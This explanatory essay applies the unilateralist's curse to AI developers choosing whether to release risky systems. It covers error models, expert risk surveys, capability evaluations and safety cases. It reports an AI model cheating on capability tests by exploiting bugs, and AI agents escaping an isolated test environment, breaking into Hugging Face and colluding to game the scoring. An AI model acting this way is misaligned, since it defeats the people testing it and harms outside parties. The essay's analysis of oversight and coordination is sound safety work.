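# The unilateralist's curse and coordination among AI researchers on dangerous capabilities

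## What is the unilateralist's curse?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any member can act alone, based on their own estimate of the common good. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) described the problem under that name in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a working paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It matters for artificial intelligence because several developers may each be able to build or release a system whose dangers they judge differently.

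*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with an imagined case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. They have to decide whether to publish. Publication could help people prepare defences, but it could also show somebody how to make a terrible weapon. Most of the group think the risk is too great. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become public.

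The scientist who talks is careful and means well, and he may be right that talking does good. The problem is that his colleagues' judgment had no effect on the outcome, and would have had none even if there had been ten times as many of them.

Bostrom and colleagues call this a unilateralist situation, one in which each member of a group can undertake or spoil an initiative regardless of what the others think. The initiative can be almost any act that affects other people. In another of their cases, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree.

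This should worry even a group of very competent governments. Suppose the aerosol plan is a bad idea, and each of the twenty governments has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging it a good one. The chance that all twenty judge it correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that the plan goes ahead is about 64%.

### The model

Instead of using that fixed 5%, the 2016 model has N agents each estimate the value of the same initiative. The true value, V*, is positive if the initiative would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. No agent knows V*, so each relies on an estimate, which is V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Every agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero and otherwise does nothing.

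Now let V* be negative, so that everyone ought to leave the initiative alone. An agent goes wrong when its error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means an error greater than −V*. Write F for the cumulative distribution of the error, so that F(x) is the probability that an error comes out at x or below. One agent then holds back, correctly, with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that the harmful initiative goes ahead is the remainder:

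1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, F(1) is 0.841, so a single agent launches the initiative 15.9% of the time. Two agents both hold back with probability 0.841 × 0.841, or about 0.708, so there is a 29.2% chance that at least one of them acts. The middle column of the table extends this calculation to ten agents, and the columns beside it show the results for a milder and a worse initiative.

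| Number of agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |

Bostrom and colleagues write that for V* = −1 the figure passes 50% at four agents. It is actually just under 50% at four and clearly over 50% at five, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

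V* = −1 means that the harm is about as large as the typical error people make in estimating it. Where nobody can estimate consequences well, that could be an enormous harm. If better knowledge halved these errors, the same initiative would move from the middle column to the right-hand one, where ten agents launch it about one time in five instead of four times in five.

It also follows that moderately harmful initiatives cause the largest expected losses. A barely harmful initiative almost always goes ahead but does little damage, while hardly any agents mistake a flagrantly harmful one for a beneficial one. If all agents act on their own judgment, the expected result is V* × (1 − F(−V*)^N). With five agents and normally distributed errors, the expected loss peaks near V* = −1.

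A good initiative is more likely to go ahead when more agents can undertake it. At V* = +1, a lone agent wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, whereas five agents all hold back only about once in ten thousand. With many independent actors, somebody is therefore very likely to try any worthwhile initiative, but for the same reason it is hard to ensure that nobody tries a harmful one.

As the group grows, the chance of a mistaken launch approaches certainty. Bostrom and colleagues prove this in a note to the working paper and give the one exception. If errors have an upper limit and the initiative's harm exceeds that limit, no agent can overestimate the initiative by enough to launch it, so the chance stays at zero however many agents there are.

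All the agents want the common good and disagree only about whether the initiative serves it. Excluding selfish people from the group would therefore not change any of the figures in the table.

The curse doesn't require individual bias either. Each agent's estimate is right on average, but the group leans towards action because one agent can act however many others decide against it. Optimism would make matters worse, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this is a separate problem, since an optimist can go wrong alone. Pessimism helps less than one might hope. If every agent underrated the initiative by one unit, the figures in the middle column would become those in the right-hand column, and about thirty agents would be enough to bring the chance that someone acts back to one half. The curse and a general pessimism may sometimes cancel out, though Bostrom and colleagues suspect that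 this is rare.

### The winner's curse and the jury theorem

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Capen, Clapp and Campbell) had described this structure in auctions decades earlier, in 1971, as Thaler (1988) recounts in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies bid for the right to drill the same tract. The oil is worth roughly the same to whoever gets it, but nobody knows how much there is, and geologists' estimates vary widely. The winner tends to be a company whose geologists guessed high, so it is likely to be disappointed even if the estimates are right on average. According to a book extract in Fortune (2025), the engineers realised that their winning bids were skewed towards the sites about which their geologists had been most hopeful. They added that a bidder who has beaten two or three rivals may feel fine, but one who has beaten fifty should feel "ill".

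Experts can disagree widely about what something is worth. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

In an experiment that Thaler describes, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran 48 sealed-bid auctions in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8. The students' mean estimate of the value was only $5.13, but the mean winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. A group can thus be too pessimistic on average and still leave the decision to someone who is much too confident.

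Group size also mattered. In John Kagel and Dan Levin's laboratory auctions, small groups of bidders made money, while groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction on average.

Evidence from real markets is more mixed. One analysis of 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases, issued between 1954 and 1969, found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. A second team studied the same lease sales using different assumptions about interest rates and oil prices, and concluded that the companies would have made a profit. But 12 of the 18 most active bidders in that analysis would have earned more by bidding less. These results are decent evidence that experienced firms overestimate the value of what they win, but weaker evidence that they lose money as a result.

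The winner's curse arises only when the thing for sale has a common value, meaning one that is the same for every bidder, and the same condition applies to the unilateralist's curse. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) gives two contrasting examples. A raw diamond will fetch the same resale price whichever dealer cuts it, so the highest bidder may well have overestimated its value. But the value of dinner with a celebrity at a charity auction depends on each guest's taste, so the highest bidder may simply want the dinner most, which is not a mistake.

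According to Bostrom and colleagues, the winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse share a structure, but the bidder wants a good deal for itself, while the unilateralist wants a good result for everyone. A bidder that overpays therefore bears the loss itself, and a company that keeps overpaying will eventually learn or go out of business. When a unilateralist is wrong, the harm falls mostly on other people, so there is less reason to expect unilateralists to learn from experience.

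This can seem to conflict with the idea that groups judge better than individuals. The classic statement of that idea is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, which concerns a group choosing between two options by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the proof and good reasons to doubt that real voters are ever this independent.

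The two results are consistent. In the earlier example of five agents facing an initiative of value −1, each agent alone is right 84.1% of the time, and a majority is right 96.9% of the time. But in a unilateralist situation all five have to be right, which happens only 42.2% of the time.

As a group grows, its average estimate gets closer to the truth, while its highest estimate rises further above it. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, with normal errors of standard deviation 1. When V* = −1, the average of five estimates is above zero just 1.3% of the time, and the average of ten less than 0.1%. But the highest of two estimates exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average, the highest of four by 1.03, the highest of five by 1.16 and the highest of ten by 1.54. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated these excesses in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces them in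 *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Smith and Winkler studied one decision-maker comparing several options of equal value, but the arithmetic is the same for several people estimating one option. On average, the most optimistic of four agents will therefore value an initiative worth −1 at slightly above zero, and so consider it barely worth doing.

The group may collectively have enough information to avoid a mistake, and each new member adds more. It still makes the mistake because the most optimistic member's estimate alone determines whether anyone acts.

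### When any one member can block

The curse also works in reverse: when something can happen only if everyone takes part, any one member can prevent it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Norse myth, in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so Baldr remains dead.

Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, whose five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto any non-procedural resolution. Suppose a beneficial resolution has a value of +1, and the five members judge it with the same errors as before. Each has a 15.9% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one vetoes it is 57.8%. This is the earlier calculation with the sign reversed. The outcome now depends on the most pessimistic estimate, so the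 group does less than it should.

The fit is imperfect because, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, many vetoes reflect national interest and not an honest difference over the common good. They also note that governments regularly defend their vetoes in terms of the common good, as the United States did in 2011 when it blocked a resolution condemning Israeli settlements on the ground that it would hinder peace talks. Outsiders can't easily tell how sincere such defenses are, and the same doubt applies to most real cases of both kinds.

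Giving every member a veto would stop rash initiatives, but it would also stop many worthwhile ones, as in the spoiler case.

### What the argument needs

The unilateralist's curse applies only to agents who share an aim. The model treats a high estimate of an action's value as a mistake, which makes sense only if everyone is trying to answer the same question. If the scientist who disclosed the HIV variant cared less than his colleagues about biological weapons, his judgment would differ from theirs without being an error, and the group would face a conflict of values. If he disclosed it to become famous, the group would face a conflict of interest. Either conflict may be serious, but the model of the curse does not describe it.

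Their errors also have to be at least partly independent. If all five agents relied on the same flawed report, they would all be right or wrong together, and five would be no more dangerous than one. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two estimates, each equally likely to be high or low. The chance that at least one is high is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they always move together. Complete independence is unrealistic because people in the same field read the same papers and learn the same methods, but partial independence is enough to produce the curse. If half of the variance in each agent's error comes from a shared source, at least one of five agents launches the initiative of value −1 about 41% of the time, compared with 57.8% under full independence and 15.9% for a single agent.

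The curse also requires that one actor be able to carry out the initiative alone, which depends on physical and legal facts. One person can make a disclosure at a conference, for example. If an initiative instead needed the joint resources of any two of the five agents, the chance of a mistaken launch would drop from 57.8% to 18.1%. This condition is probably the first to check when assessing whether a field is exposed to the curse, because it is much easier to find out who could act alone than to measure how independent anyone's judgment is.

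The model also assumes that agents are naive, meaning that each acts on its own estimate and ignores what the others' restraint might imply about that estimate. Agents who took this into account would act less often. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people wrongly talk as if the curse applies to all kinds of agents.

Bostrom and colleagues hold that the curse also applies, in a milder form, to actions that can be undone. People waste effort reversing each other's mistakes, harm may occur before anyone notices it, and two camps can get stuck, with one repeatedly taking an action and the other undoing it.

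If an action is irreversible, the person who takes it can't correct the mistake later. In 1859 an Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, remarking, by one report, that a few of them "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland, and Austin could not have undone the introduction even if he had changed his mind.

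When an act is irreversible, the risk also grows over time, because a decision to hold back can be reversed later but a decision to go ahead can't. A group that keeps a discovery secret this year has to keep it secret next year too, after some members have left, others have joined and a few have changed their minds. Each reconsideration is another chance for someone's estimate of the act's value to come out above zero. The effective group size is therefore closer to the number of occasions on which someone might decide to act than to the number of members, although a person's successive judgments are far from independent. Publishing a dangerous method increases the risk further, because every reader with the means to use it becomes another agent who can act alone.

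Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose the principle of conformity, under which agents in a unilateralist situation should reduce how often they act alone by enough to cancel the curse. Agents can do this by pooling what they know, discounting their own estimates, or deferring to the group.

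## Why does a capability without a safety theory bring on the curse?

The chance of a mistaken launch depends on how harmful the launch would be, how many agents can act, and how badly each may misjudge the act. AI developers make systems more capable mostly by training larger models on more data and keeping whatever works, and other developers can copy this method. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting when such a system will behave as intended. The number of groups able to build a powerful system can therefore grow while each group's ability to judge it stays poor.

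Here the initiative is training or deploying a system, and V* is the good the system would do for everyone, minus the harm. A developer's error in estimating V* comes mainly from misjudging the system's reliability. The developer has to guess whether the system will still behave as intended when millions of people use it for purposes nobody tested and some try to misuse it. A developer who overestimates the system's reliability will overestimate V*.

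A safety theory would shrink this error by giving researchers a tested way to predict when a system will behave reliably, including in conditions nobody has tried. Structural engineers have a similar theory for bridges. They can calculate whether a bridge will bear a load it has never carried, and two competent firms will get much the same answer.

AI developers rely instead on tests, comparison with earlier models, and judgment. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that researchers did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Hubinger also said that the risk from today's models remains low, so the lack of a plan mainly concerns future systems.

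### How much the size of the error matters

Suppose the five independent agents in the earlier example are developers who could each deploy the same system, and that deploying it is worth −1. If their errors have a standard deviation of 1, at least one of them deploys it 57.8% of the time. The figure falls to 10.9% with a standard deviation of 0.5 and rises to 84.2% with a standard deviation of 2. If the developers knew nothing about the system's reliability, each might as well toss a coin, and the chance that all five held back would be 1 in 32.

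Large errors also make a launch uninformative. At a standard deviation of 2, at least one of the five developers deploys a good system (V* = +1) 99.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the bad one. An onlooker therefore learns almost nothing from a launch about whether the system is safe. At a standard deviation of 0.5, somebody still deploys the good system practically every time, but the bad one only about one time in nine.

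An imperfect safety theory could still help. Five independent developers would together be no more dangerous than one developer with errors of 1 if each reduced its errors to about 0.55. With ten developers, each would have to reach about 0.47, so cutting errors by a little more than half makes up for having ten times as many developers. Nobody has measured real developers' errors on this scale, so these figures illustrate the effect but don't estimate how likely a particular release is.

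### When developers make the same mistakes

AI developers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they train similar models, use many of the same public tests and hire one another's staff. The table shows the effect of correlated errors for five developers when V* = −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means all five developers make exactly the same error.

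| Correlation between errors | Someone deploys when each acts alone | The average of the five estimates favors deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Shared blind spots weaken the curse. At a correlation of 1, any number of developers is only as dangerous as one. They also make pooling estimates less useful, so the right-hand column rises as the middle one falls. Developers who pool independent estimates almost never launch the harmful system, but pooling doesn't help if their errors are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, even the average of a thousand estimates is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones, so agreement among developers can look like strong evidence when it comes from a single shared assumption.

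Forecasts of AI progress offer some evidence of shared error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on three standard tests. (Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics.) Consulting each other would not have corrected this mistake.

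AI systems themselves provide a more extreme example. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Kauk warns that their answers "are not independent judgments", since they probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts. A safety team that consulted dozens of these models might get much the same opinion each time.

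A safety theory would create its own version of this problem. Developers who all relied on it would make smaller errors, but their remaining errors would be more alike, and if the theory were wrong, the developers could all fail together. This is a good reason to insist on testing the theory in conditions its inventors did not choose.

### How developers judge what is reliable enough

Without a theory, developers have three main tools: capability evaluations, thresholds and safety cases.

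In a capability evaluation, testers give a system tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help make a weapon. A system that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails might still have it if the testers asked in the wrong way.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn this asymmetry into a formula. They place all dangers on one scale of severity, on which the system has a true level, y_t. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test catches the system. Since no test can catch a danger that isn't there, the estimate can be too low but never too high. How far it falls short depends on r, the sensitivity of the tests at each level:

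P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity is 1 at every level, the estimate falls at least one unit short of the truth with probability e^−1, or about 37%. Doubling the sensitivity reduces this to about 14%. When systems improve faster than the tests do, sensitivity is lowest at the top of the scale, where it matters most, and developers notice late that a system has crossed a dangerous level. Using one scale for every danger is a drastic simplification, and Bova and colleagues did not fit their simulations to real test results. The errors would still be one-sided in a more realistic model.

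It also makes the curse worse. In the basic model, errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, but developers who take a clean test result at face value all err towards optimism. If this raised each developer's estimate of V* by half a unit, the 57.8% would become 84.2%. Developers can correct for the bias, but they have to guess how large it is.

A threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has committed in advance to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for AI systems that can improve AI. Fixing the level beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result. But someone still has to choose the level and decide whether an unclear result means a system has reached it. Bova and colleagues point out that such commitments were voluntary when they wrote, and that a developer that broke one faced no explicit consequences.

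Safety cases are the most ambitious of the tools, and developers borrowed the idea from older industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes one as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. The developer has to show that the probability of a catastrophe over a fixed period is below an acceptable limit, for instance 0.1%. The paper sorts the possible arguments into four kinds.

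The simplest argument for safety is inability, meaning that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. A red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways to cause one, sets tasks that any such attempt would require, and shows that the system fails them even after training on them. The argument depends on the red team being nearly as inventive as everybody who will later use the system, including people who connect it to software that doesn't exist yet.

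A control argument is that safeguards will stop the system from doing harm, although it could do harm if unrestricted. The red team now has to show that neither the system nor its users can get around those safeguards, and again it can check only the methods it thinks of.

A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't. Evaluators observe its behavior in many situations and infer that it will behave the same way in use. But conditions in use will differ from the tests, and a rare input may trigger a failure that the evaluators never saw. The system might also be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that showing advanced systems are safe despite these possibilities will probably take fundamental research advances.

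The last kind is deference, in which trustworthy AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. It first requires a successful argument that the advisers are trustworthy, and Kauk's result suggests that it also requires evidence that several advisers provide more assurance than one.

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. They expect developers to rely first on arguments from inability, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as systems become more powerful. If they are right, developers will depend mainly on the arguments that most need a safety theory.

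### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. A long horizon matters for safety because it suggests that the model could carry out long projects, including AI research, on its own.

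The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the instructions ruled out. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

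Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and the highest at nearly seven full-time working weeks. The same runs thus give estimates that differ more than twentyfold, depending on how rule-breaking is scored. There is a case for both figures, since a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding an exploit that the testers had missed may itself take considerable skill.

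Sampling error added to the uncertainty. The 95% interval around 11.3 hours ran from 5 to 40 hours, and the interval around 71 hours ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, and METR judged that model a low-risk step from its predecessors.

METR considered none of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable, and METR may well have been right. But extrapolating from a trend works only until a model departs from it, and the test meant to detect a departure had failed.

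METR was somewhat reassured by the model's misbehavior, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Without a theory of how training shapes such models, careful people can look at the same record of good behavior and disagree about whether the model is safer or just better at hiding.

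### A test environment that did not hold

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents (AI systems acting on their own over many steps) left an environment believed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know this was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI invited the outside groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to the summary of their findings in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get around it.

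In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this was a control argument with a false premise. The researchers' care in designing the tasks didn't matter if the barrier around the agents could fail. The harm also came before any decision to release the agents, so an initiative in the model's sense can be as early and routine as running a safety test.

The incident suggests how large these errors can be, since a leading company misjudged something as basic as whether its agents could get out. It is not itself a case of the unilateralist's curse, because only one developer was involved. Insider.gr also reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, which is roughly what one would expect if they had all trusted the same kinds of barrier. If they had, asking a rival for a second opinion beforehand might only have given false comfort.

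### How far experts disagree

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 of them.

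In one question, respondents estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%, so estimates varied widely even among people who publish in the same field.

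The survey's response rate was about 10%, so it may over-represent people with strong views. AI Impacts thinks it also probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less in those venues. Those researchers' estimates are the ones that would decide a launch.

The wording of a question also affects the estimates a good deal. In the 2023 round, Katja Grace and her colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Similar questions produced answers 56 years apart, so the individual estimates must be very noisy.

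The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that answers repeated surveys at greater length. In the first three waves, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. For the ninth wave, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr gives the results:

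| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Both groups' figures roughly doubled when the institute told them to assume rapid AI progress. The figures are lower than those from AI Impacts partly because the question sets an end date and excludes disempowerment that kills nobody.

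A looser definition of catastrophe gives higher estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030 under business as usual, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

Superforecasters worry less than experts do, and the gap does not seem to come from different views about the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does. The two groups probably disagree about what happens once such systems exist, a question a safety theory would help answer.

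Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Skill at forecasting the next three years also may not carry over to events that have never happened.

People who have worked inside the leading companies disagree at least as much. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence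 Could Kill Humans*.

All these figures concern AI in general. A developer deciding whether to release one model faces a narrower question and has test results to draw on, so estimates of V* for that model may well vary less than the surveys suggest. The estimates should vary more as models become more capable and the tests less conclusive.

### Error, values or interest

Since the model covers only honest error, it matters how much of this disagreement comes from different values or from an interest in launching. To separate error from values, suppose that a system brings a benefit B if it works and does harm H if it fails, which happens with probability p. Deployment is worthwhile if (1 − p)B > pH, or equivalently if p < B/(B + H). Now take two developers who agree that p is 5%. One thinks the harm would be 10 times as large as the benefit, so it accepts any risk below 9.1% and deploys.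 The other thinks it would be 30 times as large, so its limit is 3.2% and it holds back. If the two differ only in how much they care about the people harmed, neither has made a factual error, and the model of the curse can't be used to decide which of them is right.

The AI Impacts survey shows signs of this. When asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Since 51% had put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, a fair number seem to have seen a serious danger and still not wanted to slow down. They may think the benefits are worth the risk, which is partly a value judgment, or that slowing down wouldn't make AI safer, which is a factual belief and could be wrong.

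For an older study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together forecasters who were concerned about AI and others who were skeptical to examine why they disagreed. The two groups differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They looked for questions whose answers would narrow that gap, but the best one they found would have narrowed it by only about one point. They were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon harm would come and what form it would take. That looks more like a difference in factual expectations than in values, but few near-term events would show either side that it was wrong.

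Self-interest is harder to rule out. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, whom SMARTmania also quotes, invites people to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Irving criticizes companies for overstating how far they face a pure coordination problem, since each of them could stop. However, commercial motives can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters and academic researchers also disagree widely, and most of them have no product to launch.

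Real disputes probably mix all three, but developers could make them easier to separate by publishing their estimated probability of catastrophe and the highest probability they would accept before each launch. The safety cases that Clymer and colleagues propose already require both numbers. Developers who accept the same limit but estimate different probabilities are in the situation the model describes, and they have reason to compare evidence. More evidence won't resolve their disagreement if they estimate the same probability but accept different limits. If a developer's estimate tends to fall just before a launch, outsiders have reason to suspect that self-interest is influencing it.

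## Would rational researchers avoid the curse?

The agents in the basic model are naive. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that rational agents would fare better. A rational agent would ask one more question before acting, and the answer would often make it hold back.

If one of his colleagues is going to disclose the airborne HIV variant anyway, the choice of the scientist who wants to disclose it makes no difference. His choice matters only if everyone else stays silent, so he should ask what disclosure is worth if all his colleagues have considered it and decided against it. He may still be right, but he has to weigh their judgment against his own, and he can do this without asking them what they think.

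Bostrom and colleagues made the same point in 2016, borrowing it from auctions. A rational bidder for an oil tract considers what the tract is worth if their own estimate is the highest, and bids less as a result. Economists call this bid shading.

### How much more caution is rational?

To calculate the adjustment, agents need some idea of how good such initiatives usually are. Bostrom and colleagues assume that the initiatives' true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that agents' errors have the same spread. Under these assumptions, a lone agent should act if its estimate is above zero, each of two agents should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

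Suppose an agent estimates the value of an action at 0.3. Half of the variation in estimates is noise, so an agent acting alone should expect a true value of 0.15 and go ahead. If there are two agents, its choice matters only when the other's estimate was below 0.54. Given this, the expected value falls to about −0.1, so the agent should hold back.

The table applies the same assumptions to more agents and compares them with naive ones.

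| Number of agents | Best threshold | Harmful initiative (V* = −1) goes ahead, naive agents | Harmful initiative goes ahead, careful agents | Good initiative (V* = +1) never happens, careful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 10.4% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 82.2% | 5.9% | 2.6% |

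Careful agents avoid the curse here, and as their group grows they become less likely both to take a bad initiative and to miss a good one. This is because each acts only on strong evidence, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who has strong evidence when the initiative is good. Their caution still means that five of them miss the good initiative about one time in twenty, whereas five naive agents almost never would.

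The thresholds are right only if the agents know how values and errors are distributed, how many others could act, that their errors are independent, and that everyone else is using the same threshold. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this. People's ability to calculate is limited, and the value of a real initiative can rarely be expressed as a single number.

### Fifteen scientists who can't talk

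In the LessWrong post's simpler model, each of n scientists can write a paper or stay silent, and the paper appears if anyone writes it. The paper is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. The scientists all want the same outcome, and each privately receives a signal, "good" or "bad", that is right with probability p.

Suppose each scientist writes the paper whenever her signal is good. The post asks whether this is an equilibrium, meaning that no scientist could do better by changing her behavior alone. A scientist with a good signal makes a difference only if the other n − 1 have stayed silent, and under this rule they stay silent only when their signals are bad. She therefore has one good signal against n − 1 bad ones, and the probability that the paper is good is

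1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

Suppose every scientist publishes if her own signal is good. One scientist's choice then matters only when all the others have bad signals. If signals are independent and 75% accurate, and publishing is initially as likely to be beneficial as harmful, the chance that it is beneficial in that case is 25% with three scientists and about one in 1.6 million with fifteen. She should therefore stay silent despite her good signal, so acting on one's own signal is not an equilibrium.

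Universal silence isn't an equilibrium either, provided that p is higher than q, the probability of the paper being good above which the scientists would want it published. If all the others would stay silent whatever their signals were, a scientist with a favorable signal learns nothing from their silence. She then has only her own signal to go on, and it makes the paper 75% likely to be good, so she should write it.

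The way out is to randomize. In the equilibrium that the post derives, scientists with bad signals stay silent, and those with good signals write the paper with some probability g. The value of g has to leave a scientist with a good signal exactly indifferent between writing and silence, assuming that her choice is decisive:

p/(1 − p) × [(1 − pg) / (1 − (1 − p)g)]^(n − 1) = q/(1 − q)

The first term is the odds that the paper is good, given her own signal. The bracket is the probability that another scientist stays silent if the paper is good, divided by the probability that he stays silent if it is bad. For fifteen scientists with 75% accurate signals and a threshold of 50%, the equation becomes 3 × [(1 − 0.75g)/(1 − 0.25g)]^14 = 1. Solving it gives a g of about 0.145, so each scientist with a good signal writes the paper only about 15% of the time.

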